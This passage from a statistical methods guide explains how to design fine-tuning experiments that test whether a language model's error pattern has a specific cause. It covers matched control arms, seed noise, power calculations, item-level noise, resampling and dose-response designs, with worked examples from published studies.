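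For trigonometry, the control is an equally narrow set of problems on a topic where the model does well, or on a group that looked weak in the search but proved normal when the model was tested on fresh items. Data built from a rival explanation is even more informative. Zeng and colleagues trained arms on data built from the weakness profiles that two competing methods produced, with 128 examples in each arm.

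*How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) lists three ways to build data that pairs targeted inputs with uninformative answers. The experimenter can replace each answer with a different valid label, attach it to another question, or keep its format but remove its content.

*OraclePhys* (2026) used an arm of this type in a study of structural mechanics, where models learned to rank the storeys of a building by how far they drift. The arm kept the same questions and answer format but shuffled the rankings. The resulting model performed much like the untrained one, so the format alone had taught it nothing useful.

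Training on uninformative answers can still change a model. In reinforcement learning, where a model gets rewards for its answers instead of examples to imitate, the equivalent is a random reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a well-known case in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse.

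One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly made calculation problems, and there only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled, because the studies differ in their prompts, models and training settings. Whatever the cause, a large gain in the scrambled arm shows that the target slice can improve for reasons unrelated to the content of the answers. Random rewards can also have no effect, as expected. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos used reinforcement learning to stop a model from skipping the requested answer format, the rate of skipping fell from 24% to 2.5% with real rewards and stayed flat with random ones.

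Training on wrong answers can also harm the model, which makes the targeted arm look better by comparison. The shuffled rankings in *OraclePhys* made the model worse at predicting the effects of changes to a building. The scrambled arm therefore needs comparing with the untrained model as well as with the targeted arm. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) offers a weaker hint in the other direction, reporting that deliberately mislabelled product reviews were about as good as correctly labelled ones for performance on other tasks. But accuracy was so low in both cases, for instance 4.0% and 3.3% on school mathematics, that neither model may have learned much that transferred.

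The same logic works without training. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, studied AI agents that fail at long computer security tasks. When they suspected a particular obstacle, they ran the same task under three conditions. In the "rescue" condition, the agent received a message with the information needed to get past the obstacle. In the "placebo" condition, it received a message of the same length, at the same moment, with no useful guidance. In the baseline, it received no message. They mainly compared rescue with placebo, because any interruption might change what an agent does next. In a fine-tuning test, a matched control arm serves the same purpose as the placebo.

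### Keeping the budget and settings equal

Zeng and colleagues used the same settings for every arm. On MATH, they trained each model for three passes over its 128 examples in batches of eight, for a total of 48 weight updates. Choosing the learning rate that works best on the targeted arm and then applying it to all the arms would give the targeted arm an advantage. It is fairer to fix the settings beforehand or to search equally hard for each arm.

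Two datasets with the same number of examples can provide different amounts of training. Trigonometry solutions may be longer than average, so 1,000 of them may contain more text than 1,000 generic solutions. Matching the datasets on length as well as number of examples avoids this.

Mixing targeted examples into a larger dataset can also reduce training on the original data. In Dobhal and Singh's main experiment, the number of training steps per pass stayed fixed when they added images, so the new images displaced some of the original ones. The arm with nothing added therefore trained more on the original data. When they later let the number of steps grow, from 253 to 341 per pass for one model design, the difference between targeted and random images stayed within the noise.

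### Choosing the test items

The test set includes the target slice, to measure whether the errors fell, and unrelated items, to measure whether the model got better or worse overall. Nadkarni and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they removed documents from a model's pretraining data. Accuracy fell on the targeted facts and hardly changed on the others, which is good evidence that those documents mattered for those facts in particular.

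Two kinds of related problems are especially useful for identifying what the model learned. Trigonometry problems from another benchmark show whether the improvement extends beyond the original benchmark's style, which the gains from semantic duplicates did not. Problems that share a suspected confounder but not the pattern, such as long combinations problems, test whether the confounder explains the errors instead. An average over a whole benchmark would hide these differences.

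The experimenter should also record how often each arm fails to give its answer in the requested form. After Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned an OpenAI model, its score on Greek mathematics problems fell from 90.7% to 78.6%, but it scored 94.4% among the answers it gave in the requested form. Those may have been the easier problems, but much of the apparent loss seems to have come from formatting. A targeted arm could likewise gain on its slice by learning the answer format without getting any better at trigonometry.

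### The specificity contrast

The *specificity contrast* combines the main results into one number. It is the targeted arm's advantage over the matched control on the target slice, minus its advantage on other items:

specificity contrast = (T<sub>slice</sub> − C<sub>slice</sub>) − (T<sub>other</sub> − C<sub>other</sub>)

T and C are the accuracies of the targeted and control arms. Here is an invented example, with a generic arm as the control:

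| | Target slice | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 40% | 75% |
| Targeted arm | 46% | 76% |
| Generic arm | 44% | 77% |

The targeted arm's raw gain on the slice is 46 − 40 = 6 points. The generic control arm gained 4 points there without data selected for the pattern, so the targeted arm's gain over the control is only 46 − 44 = 2 points. On other items, the targeted arm is 1 point behind the control. The specificity contrast is 2 − (−1) = 3 points.

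Comparing the gaps between the columns leads to the same result. The base model does 35 points worse on the slice than elsewhere. Generic training narrows this gap to 33 points, and targeted training narrows it to 30, 3 points more. Whether those 3 points are more than noise depends on the number of runs and test items.

Economists call this comparison a difference-in-differences, and König and colleagues mention its use in research on memorization. It cancels out any advantage that raises both columns equally, such as cleaner solutions in the targeted dataset. But equal advantages may not show up as equal numbers of points, because the base model makes 60 errors per 100 items on the slice and only 25 elsewhere, so it helps to compare the proportion of errors removed as well. In the example, generic training removes about 7% of the errors on the slice and 8% elsewhere, while targeted training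 removes 10% and 4%. Targeted training favors the slice whether the gains are measured in points or proportions.

The contrast can also be positive when targeted training does not improve performance on the slice. If the targeted arm had scored 44% on the slice and 74% elsewhere, the contrast would still be 3 points, but only because the model had become worse elsewhere. An experimenter should therefore report the gain over the control alongside the contrast, and expect both to be positive if the explanation is right.

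Both would also be positive if length were the real cause, as in the invented benchmark in the first section, because long problems are more common in the slice than elsewhere.

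## How many training runs does the test need?

If two runs that differ only in their seed can score 2 points apart, the experimenter can't conclude anything about the error pattern from one targeted run beating one control run by 2 points. The experimenter has to repeat both arms and compare their averages. The number of repeats needed depends on how much the runs vary and how small a difference matters.

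### Why two runs on the same data differ

A new seed changes the first weight update, and small differences grow as training goes on. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, such as starting weights or data order. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.22 to 0.25 points when one source varied and 0.26 when all of them did. Changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could store made accuracy vary by roughly as much.

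Fixing the seed may not remove the variation between runs, because graphics processors don't always carry out a calculation in exactly the same way. In *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026), a paper on a faster fine-tuning method, three runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and six runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.25 points. "Seed noise" therefore tends to include some variation that the seed doesn't control.

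Error bars over test items don't capture variation between training runs, because they treat the trained model as fixed and estimate only how much its score would change on other questions of the same kind. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, Hoque and Hossain (2026) fine-tuned a model to pick the one true statement about a picture out of three. With seed 42, training on 2,348 examples instead of 2,000 cut the error rate on 1,000 test items from 4.9% to 3.9%. The 95% interval for the reduction, calculated over items, ran from 0.1 to 2.0 points, excluding zero. When they trained both versions again with three new seeds, the improvement disappeared, with average error rates of 3.97% for 2,000 examples and 4.03% for 2,348.

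### One configuration, three seeds

Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who taught models to reason in Greek, learned this late in their project. Their fine-tuned models were not becoming more accurate. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Eventually they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed:

| Seed | Average score | Score on logic problems | Answers without the requested final line |
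|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation is 4.4 points and the range is 7.7. Every effect they had measured by comparing single runs was smaller than that range, and the experiment invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They could not have detected this problem from the usual error bar for a 1,000-item test, which is about ±3.4 points.

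The logic score seems to have moved because the model's answering habits changed. When one seed change lowered the score, the model went from recognizing 84.7% of true statements as true to recognizing 17.3%, because it now answered "unknown". Its accuracy on the other two kinds of statement did not change. Accuracy on a target slice made up mostly of one kind of item could rise or fall in the same way without any change in the model's ability.

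Other measurements hardly varied. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning was between 132 and 152 words. An experimenter therefore can't measure seed noise on one outcome and assume it applies to another.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of the noise. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, and this assumes the scores follow a bell curve. They may not, since two scores near 76 and one at 68.7 could equally come from a recipe that usually works and occasionally fails.

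### Calculating the number of runs

Let σ be the standard deviation among runs of the same arm, n the number of runs per arm, and δ the true difference the experimenter wants to detect. The average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), called its standard error.

The experimenter counts a difference as real if it is more than z<sub>α/2</sub> standard errors from zero. Here α is the acceptable rate of false alarms when the arms don't truly differ, and for a two-sided rate of 5%, z<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96. A true difference that sits exactly at this threshold would pass only half the time, because noise is as likely to push the result down as up. To pass more often, it has to lie a further z<sub>β</sub> standard errors above the threshold. β is the acceptable chance of missing a true difference, and 1 − β is the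 power of the test. For 80% power z<sub>β</sub> is 0.84, and for 90% it is 1.28. The smallest difference that the test can reliably detect is therefore

δ = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × ((z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>) × σ / δ)²

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this formula with σ = 4.4 and 90% power. Their largest effect from a single pair of runs was 6.3 points. Detecting an effect that size would take 2 × (3.24 × 4.4 / 6.3)² ≈ 10.2 runs per arm, which rounds up to 11. Detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take 40 per arm, and both numbers were beyond their budget.

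In the running example, the targeted arm beat the generic arm by 2 points on the target slice. If σ is 1.5 points and 80% power is enough, the formula gives 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² ≈ 8.8, so each arm needs 9 runs. Other cases at 80% power, in runs per arm:

| Seed noise (σ) | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.0 | 63 | 16 | 7 |
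| 4.4 | 304 | 76 | 34 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

These numbers are slightly too low because the formula assumes that σ is known. In practice the experimenter estimates σ from the same few runs and has to use the t-distribution, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.12 with nine runs per arm and to 2.78 with three. The correction raises 16 runs to 17 and 9 to 10, but it raises 4 to 6 and 2 to 4, so it matters most when the formula gives a small number of runs.

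Too few runs can hide a large effect. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new training method with four others and found no significant difference in one noisy environment after five seeds per method. With fifteen seeds, the new method beat each of the others (p < 0.002). A simulation based on the observed noise suggests that if the other methods' results had been 1.5 times as bad, the test would have detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

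The same formula works for the specificity contrast if σ is the standard deviation, across runs, of the target-slice score minus the score on other items. A bad run that lowers both scores equally doesn't change this difference, but a run like seed 43, whose logic score fell much further than its average, would change it if logic were the target slice.

### Seed noise varies by task and settings

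The formula's result is only as accurate as the value of σ, and published values differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In the best-known measurement, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times on four tasks, varying only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. These two factors contributed about equally to the noise. On a sentiment task with 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was 0.28 points. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 2,500 training examples, it was 6.9 points, partly because the model never learned the task in some runs.

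Five years later, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found an even wider range for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The standard deviation across five seeds ranged from 0.07 points on QQP, a test of recognizing duplicate questions, to 18.22 on a version of RTE. (They label these figures as variances, but their formula gives standard deviations.) Small training sets account for only part of this, since the correlation between training size and spread was a weak −0.25. Even on QQP, two runs gave different answers to about 4% of the questions, but the differences cancelled out in the total score.

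Seed noise is still a problem with newer models. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) puts it at about 5 points in the author's own projects, in the chapter "The Variance Budget". With that much noise, a test with 80% power needs 16 runs per arm to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. Results varied far less in Hoque and Hossain's picture task, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.38 points.

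The number of runs needed also depends on the training settings. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) fine-tuned a small model to turn questions into database queries, with three seeds for each setting. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.8 points when training adjusted all the weights, 3.6 with a rank-16 adapter and 6.3 with a rank-2 adapter.

A poor learning rate, which makes the weight updates too large or too small, can also increase the variation between runs. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models to recognize unsafe prompts, mostly with 15 seeds per condition. For one model trained with an adapter, the standard deviation fell from 1.99 points at a conventional learning rate to 0.65 at a rate chosen on separate validation items. By the formula, this reduces the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point difference from 16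 per arm to 2, or to about 4 after the t correction, so a short search for better settings can save a lot of training. It can also change which method scores higher. Training all the weights beat the adapter by 2.1 points at the conventional rates, but the adapter was 0.4 points ahead when both rates were tuned.

| Source | What the model learned | Standard deviation among seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
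| Dodge and colleagues | Sentiment; whether one sentence follows from another | 0.28; 6.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Duplicate questions; a version of RTE | 0.07; 18.22 |
| *How Small Can You Go?* | Database queries | 0.8 to 6.3 |
| Alderete and colleagues | Recognizing unsafe prompts | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| Hoque and Hossain | True statements about pictures | 0.12 to 0.38 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Reasoning in Greek | 4.4 |

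Such a table can serve as a warning, but it can't supply σ for a team's own test. The team has to train one arm several times and measure the spread on the target slice, because a small slice is noisier than a whole benchmark. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) explains why. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After long training, individual items flipped between right and wrong from run to run almost independently of one another. The standard deviation was 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 that fully independent flips would give.

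Suppose that a fifth of the items are borderline and that each run has an independent 50% chance of getting each of those right. The score would then have a standard deviation of about 0.35 points on a benchmark of 4,000 items, and about 1.1 points on a target slice of 400. But Jordan found that after short training, and when fine-tuning the larger version of BERT, some runs were better than others on unseen items too. A larger test set reduces the noise from borderline items but can't remove real differences between runs.

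Results may also vary more between seeds in some arms than in others. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports training a Llama 2 model on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. One seed showed no loss of accuracy, another lost 11% and another collapsed completely. A control arm trained on scrambled answers could vary this much, so it might need more runs than the targeted arm.

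### What few runs can prove

A permutation test shows how little evidence three runs can provide. If the choice of training data made no difference, every score could equally have come from either arm. The experimenter lists every way of dividing the scores between the two arms, and the p-value is the share of those divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

With three runs in each arm, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores between the arms. The best possible result is that all three targeted runs beat all three controls. Only that division and the one that swaps the two arms give a difference that large, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. It can't go lower even if the arms are 30 points apart. Four runs per arm allow 70 divisions and a minimum p-value of 0.029, while five allow 252 and a minimum of 0.008.

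A t-test can give smaller p-values with three runs because it assumes the scores follow a bell curve. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) reports one-sided p-values below 0.005 from three seeds per model design. This is reasonable when the gap is many times the spread, as it was there. But three scores are too few to check the assumption, and the three from the Greek study give some reason to doubt it.

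One accuracy result in the Greek study did hold up. Over the whole project, Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained 15 versions of the same Qwen model that fell into two groups. Six trained only on examples with written-out reasoning, and the other nine went through a second phase that added about 59,000 examples without reasoning. The six averaged 73.6 and the nine averaged 66.7, a difference of 6.9 points. When each of the six was paired with each of the nine, the reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 pairs. There are 5,005 ways to divide 15 models into groups of six and nine, and only about four of them give a difference this large, so p = 0.0008.

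This difference is smaller than the 7.7 points that separated two runs of the same configuration, but it is still convincing evidence against chance because averaging over many runs cancels most of the noise. The earlier difference of 6.3 points between one run of each type provided almost no evidence.

The comparison used leftover runs from a long project, and the dataset version also varied within both groups, which more seeds would not fix. When the permutation test swaps only models trained on the same version, there are just 16 possible arrangements. The actual arrangement ranks second, giving a p-value of 0.125, and the lowest possible p-value was 0.0625. The effect may also be specific to Qwen, since an OpenAI model showed the opposite order, with one run of each type. Part of the gap was in formatting. The reasoning-only models omitted the requested answer line in 2–12% of their answers,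 and the others omitted it in 33–40%. A team that plans its runs in advance can avoid the dataset version problem by training both groups on every version.

### New seeds and new data

Results can also depend on which dataset happened to be generated. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which studies how models pass on traits through training data, used five seeds per condition but trained all five runs on the same generated dataset, so its error bars leave out the variation between generated datasets.

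The explanation's prediction is about data sampled around the error pattern in general. If an experimenter generates 128 trigonometry problems once and they happen to resemble the test items, every run will benefit, whatever its seed, and adding seeds will only make the misleading result look more certain. Generating a new dataset for each run, in both arms, includes the variation between datasets in σ. When that is impractical, two or three datasets per arm with several seeds each will at least show whether the result depends on the particular examples.

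### Sharing seeds and choosing among them

Many experimenters give both arms the same list of seeds and compare the runs in pairs. If a seed raises both arms' scores, the shared effect cancels out in the difference. The standard error of the difference becomes σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n), where ρ is the correlation between the arms' scores across the shared seeds. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed.

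It is risky to count on shared seeds to narrow the interval. When Alderete and colleagues compared two ways of training across 15 shared seeds, the two sets of results had a correlation of −0.36, so pairing widened the 90% interval from 1.17–2.95 points to 1.08–3.04. Summers and Dinneen's work suggests why sharing seeds may not help. If slightly changing one weight is enough to lead a run to a different result, so is changing the training data. Dodge and colleagues found some evidence the other way, since certain starting values did well on several tasks. One of them ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth.

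The two arms can share seeds without harm, but analyzing the runs as pairs can make a significant result impossible when there are few of them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the permutation test for pairs, which flips the sign of each pair's difference in every possible way. Five pairs allow only 32 combinations of signs, so p can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. With five unpaired runs per arm, p can be as low as 0.008. An experimenter who wants to use pairs needs at least six to get p below 0.05, and should decide on the analysis before seeing the scores.

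Picking the best seed distorts the results much more. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained an image classifier with 10,000 seeds and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%. He argues that researchers search for lucky seeds without meaning to, because each time they make a small change to a recipe and retrain, they also get a new random result.

If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs will lie about 1.16 standard deviations above the average. With σ = 1.5, that is 1.7 points, so a team that compares its best targeted run with a typical control run will see most of a 2-point effect even when there is none. The best of Hoque and Hossain's 16 models had an error rate of 3.5%, but three more runs of the same recipe averaged 4.07%.

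Sometimes the best run really is a better model, as Jordan found for the larger BERT. That helps someone who needs a single good model, but a test of an explanation has to measure the training data's average effect. If a team drops a run that collapsed, it should follow a rule it set beforehand and apply that rule to every arm.

### When there is only enough compute for three runs

Three runs per arm with σ = 1.5 give a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points around the measured difference. If the targeted arm beats the control by 2 points, the interval runs from −1.4 to 5.4, which includes both no benefit and a large one. A t-test with three runs per arm will detect a true 2-point advantage only about a quarter of the time.

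The number of arms is the first thing to reconsider, because eighteen runs can cover six arms three times each or two arms nine times each. If the main question is whether targeted data beats matched data, it makes sense to put most runs into those two arms. The other controls can have fewer, as long as nobody draws conclusions from small differences between them.

A team that still wants many arms can pool them to estimate σ. Islam shows why the spread within one arm isn't reliable. After three runs each, one method looked far less consistent than another (p = 0.03), but after a fourth run of each, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.60). Five arms with three runs each give ten degrees of freedom for estimating σ, while one arm gives two. A measured standard deviation of 4.4 points would then have a 95% interval of 3.1 to 7.7 points instead of 2.3 to 27.7. Pooling also narrows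 the interval around the difference between two arms, from ±3.4 points to about ±2.7 when σ is 1.5. Pooling only works if the arms are about equally noisy, so the team may have to exclude an arm trained on scrambled answers.

With so few runs, the report should include every run's score, since three numbers take no more room than an average with an error bar and make a failed run easy to spot. It should give the difference between the arms with its interval, and specify whether the interval accounts for variation across seeds, items or both. It should also include the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, which is 2.8 × σ√(2/n), or 3.4 points in this example. Alderete and colleagues go further and treat any observed difference smaller than this only as a limit on how large the true difference could be, even if the interval excludes zero.

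A few runs may also not be enough to show that two arms are equal. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) compared two training methods on a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The 95% interval for the difference in loss ran from −0.0114 to 0.0114. The same methods had differed by 0.0043 on a smaller model, which is well within that interval, so the larger model's result was consistent with no difference and also with a difference as large as the smaller model's.

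## How many test items and training examples does it need?

More training runs reduce seed noise but not item noise, the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of items. A narrow error pattern has few test items, so item noise often limits precision more than seed noise does. With too few training examples, fine-tuning may produce no gain even if the explanation is correct, and with too many, the model may lose other abilities.

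### The standard error of an accuracy

If a model solves a share p of m independently chosen items, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/m). This is roughly how far the score would move if the experimenter drew another m items of the same kind. In the running example, the targeted arm solves 46% of the target slice. With 400 items, the standard error is 2.5 points and the 95% interval is ±4.9 points, compared with ±15 points for 40 items.

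A benchmark needs 8,000 items for a pattern that covers 5% of it to supply 400, and many slices are much smaller. In *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025), a small Llama model's score on MMLU's computer science questions fell from 47% to 34% after fine-tuning. Each score had a standard error of about 5 points, which corresponds to 100 questions. The standard error of the difference was 6.9 points, so the 13-point loss fell just short of significance at the 5% level. Verma mentions a 36-item evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew to 500 items.

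### Comparing the arms item by item

That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. When both arms answer the same items, the experimenter can compare them item by item, which cancels much of the noise because hard items tend to be hard for both. Suppose the 400 slice items divide like this:

| | Control right | Control wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted right | 38% | 8% | 46% |
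| Targeted wrong | 6% | 48% | 54% |
| Total | 44% | 56% | 100% |

Only the items on which the arms disagree affect the difference. If b is the share that only the targeted arm gets right and c is the share that only the control gets right, the difference is b − c and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / m) = √((0.08 + 0.06 − 0.02²) / 400) ≈ 1.9 points

Without pairing, the standard error would be 3.5 points. Even with pairing, the interval runs from −1.7 to 5.7 points, so 400 items are too few to tell whether a 2-point gain is real. The power calculation from the previous section, with items in place of runs, gives (2.8)² × 0.1396 / 0.02², or about 2,700 items for 80% power. An unpaired comparison would need about 9,700.

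McNemar's test applies the same idea by calculating how often a fair coin would split the disagreements at least as unevenly as the data do. Here the split is 32 to 24, which gives a probability of about 35%. Hoque and Hossain used this test on their 1,000 picture items. Their best fine-tuned model corrected 35 of the errors made by the best prompt without fine-tuning and introduced 8 new ones, a split that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.00004). Compared with another fine-tuned model, it corrected 11 errors and introduced 7 (p = 0.48).

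An experimenter who doesn't yet know how often the arms will disagree can use a rule of thumb. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the paired standard error of the difference was about the same as the standard error of one model's accuracy. By that rule, the running example would need about 4,900 items. Two copies of one model with slightly different training should usually disagree less than the rule assumes.

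The specificity contrast also needs items outside the slice, which are easier to find. If the arms disagree on 10% of 2,000 such items, including them raises the standard error only from 1.9 to 2.0 points.

### Related items and repeated answers

All these formulas assume the items are independent. A team short of trigonometry problems might take 40 and write ten variants of each. But a model that fails one variant will probably fail the others, so the 400 items carry less information than 400 separate problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that accounts for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it made the standard error three times as large.

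Language models also add noise, because they usually pick each word partly at random. In *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (2026), two sets of answers from the same model disagreed on 21–34% of items. Averaging several answers per item reduces this noise. In Miller's hypothetical example with 198 items, going from one answer per item to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the difference between two typical models must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one with averaged answers.

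Making the model always choose its most likely word is not an equivalent fix. Miller points out that the model would then always solve an item it had been solving 60% of the time and never solve one it had been solving 40% of the time. This turns the randomness within items into larger differences between them, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce.

More items and more answers can't correct a flawed scoring method either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates sources of error that shrink with averaging, such as the choice of items, from those that only a design change can reduce, such as the scoring method.

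### How seed noise and item noise combine

The 2,700 items would show whether two particular trained models differ. The explanation makes a prediction about two ways of choosing training data, so the uncertainty has to include the runs as well. For n runs per arm and m slice items, the variance of the estimated effect, which is its standard error squared, is approximately

2σ<sub>seed</sub>²/n + τ²/m + υ²/(n × m)

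- σ<sub>seed</sub> is the standard deviation, among runs of the same arm, of the accuracy each run would have on an endless supply of slice items.
- τ is the standard deviation of the effect across items. It is large if targeted training helps a lot on some trigonometry problems and does nothing, or harm, on others.
- υ² is the residual, which comes from items that flip between right and wrong from run to run. It is roughly the share of items on which two runs of the same arm disagree.

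In the running example, one targeted run and one control run disagree on 14% of items. If two runs of the same arm disagree on 10%, υ² is about 0.10 and τ² is about 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04. The previous section's seed noise of 1.5 points includes the flips, because a team would measure it on its actual test items. The flips contribute 1.1 points on 400 items. Since the squares add, this leaves 1.0 points for σ<sub>seed</sub>.

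These values give the following standard errors, in points:

| Runs per arm | 100 items | 400 items | 1,600 items | 6,400 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Detecting a 2-point effect with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.71 points. Nine runs per arm seemed sufficient in the previous section because that calculation held the test items fixed. If the conclusion is to cover trigonometry problems in general, nine runs per arm with 400 items give a power of only about 37%. Adding runs can't lower the standard error to 0.71 points, because the item term alone is √(0.04/400), or 1.0 points. With three runs per arm, the seed term alone is 0.8 points, so adding items wouldn't be enough either.

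In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured these components for software agents that search small mazes for a ball. The study compared agents with and without memory, using 30 seeds for each and 64 test mazes. Estimating the gap between the two groups to within 5 points would take 21 seeds on those same mazes, but 178 for a claim about new mazes of the same kind. In the second case, it would be more sensible to add mazes.

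### Resampling both runs and items

An experimenter can also get the interval without estimating each component. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, describe a method called the multi-bootstrap. Applied to two arms with separate seeds, it works like this:

1. Draw n runs at random from the targeted arm, allowing repeats, and do the same for the control arm.
2. Draw m items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for both arms.
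3. Compute the difference in average accuracy on the drawn runs and items.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Sellam and colleagues used it to compare two ways of making BERT associate occupations less strongly with gender. Both trained on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. One continued the training of existing models, and the other trained new models from the beginning. There were 25 models of each kind and 60 occupations in the test. Training from the beginning appeared to reduce the bias further, but the strength of the evidence depended on what they resampled:

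| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Models only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

An analysis that resampled only the models would have found a clear improvement, and 25 models per arm would have made that finding look well supported.

Resampling needs a reasonable number of runs. With three, it underestimates the variance between runs by a third on average, so the formula with a pooled estimate of seed noise is safer. If the items come in clusters, the experimenter should resample whole clusters, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question.

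Neither approach accounts for the choice of base model. Before any intervention, Sellam and colleagues measured bias scores ranging from 0.1 to 0.7 among copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds. A fine-tuning test that starts every run from one pretrained model therefore supports a conclusion only about that model.

### Trying several doses

The *dose* is the number of targeted training examples, or their share of the training mix. Most tests use one dose, so it is unclear whether another would have given a different answer. A dose-response design uses several. For example, each run might train on 2,000 examples, of which 0, 125, 500 or 2,000 are trigonometry problems and the rest are generic problems from the same source. If the explanation is right, accuracy on the target slice should rise with the dose, and faster than accuracy on other items.

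Keeping the total at 2,000 means that anything the model learns from all the data, such as the answer format, should help equally at every dose. It also lets the zero-dose arm serve as the control for all the others.

With a fixed number of runs, testing more doses leaves fewer runs for each. If there are 18 runs and the measured seed noise is 1.5 points, two doses get nine runs each, and the seed noise in the difference between them is 0.71 points. Three doses get six runs each, which raises the noise in the difference between the highest and lowest doses to 0.87 points, but the experimenter can then see whether the middle dose's result falls between the other two.

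Published results show why the control needs a dose series too. *Learning from Generalization Patterns* fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 300, 600 or 1,000 real examples. It then added half as many synthetic ones, based partly on error patterns and partly on individual mistakes. A rival method added the same number based on individual mistakes alone. Each test had 500 items:

| Real + synthetic examples | HellaSwag: patterns | HellaSwag: mistakes only | GSM8K: patterns | GSM8K: mistakes only |
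|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 + 150 | 32.6% | 28.0% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| 600 + 300 | 40.8% | 35.2% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 + 500 | 51.2% | 47.4% | 30.3% | 27.5% |

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the pattern-based method gained 18.6 points from the lowest dose to the highest, and the rival gained 19.4. The advantage of using patterns was 4.6, 5.6 and 3.8 points as the dose increased, which shows no upward trend. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the advantage grew from 0.6 to 2.8 points, but an unpaired difference on 500 items has a standard error of about 3 points, so the growth could be noise. The amount of real data also rose with the synthetic data, and the scores cover whole benchmarks instead of target slices, so these results can't isolate the effect of the targeted examples.

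The doses should also be far apart, because a 50% increase in data may be too small to show an effect even where one exists. Hoque and Hossain tried four sizes between 2,000 and 3,000 examples. Their apparent gain from extra data disappeared with new seeds, where the average error rates at the four sizes differed by only 0.1 points. Doses that differ by a factor of four are a better start.

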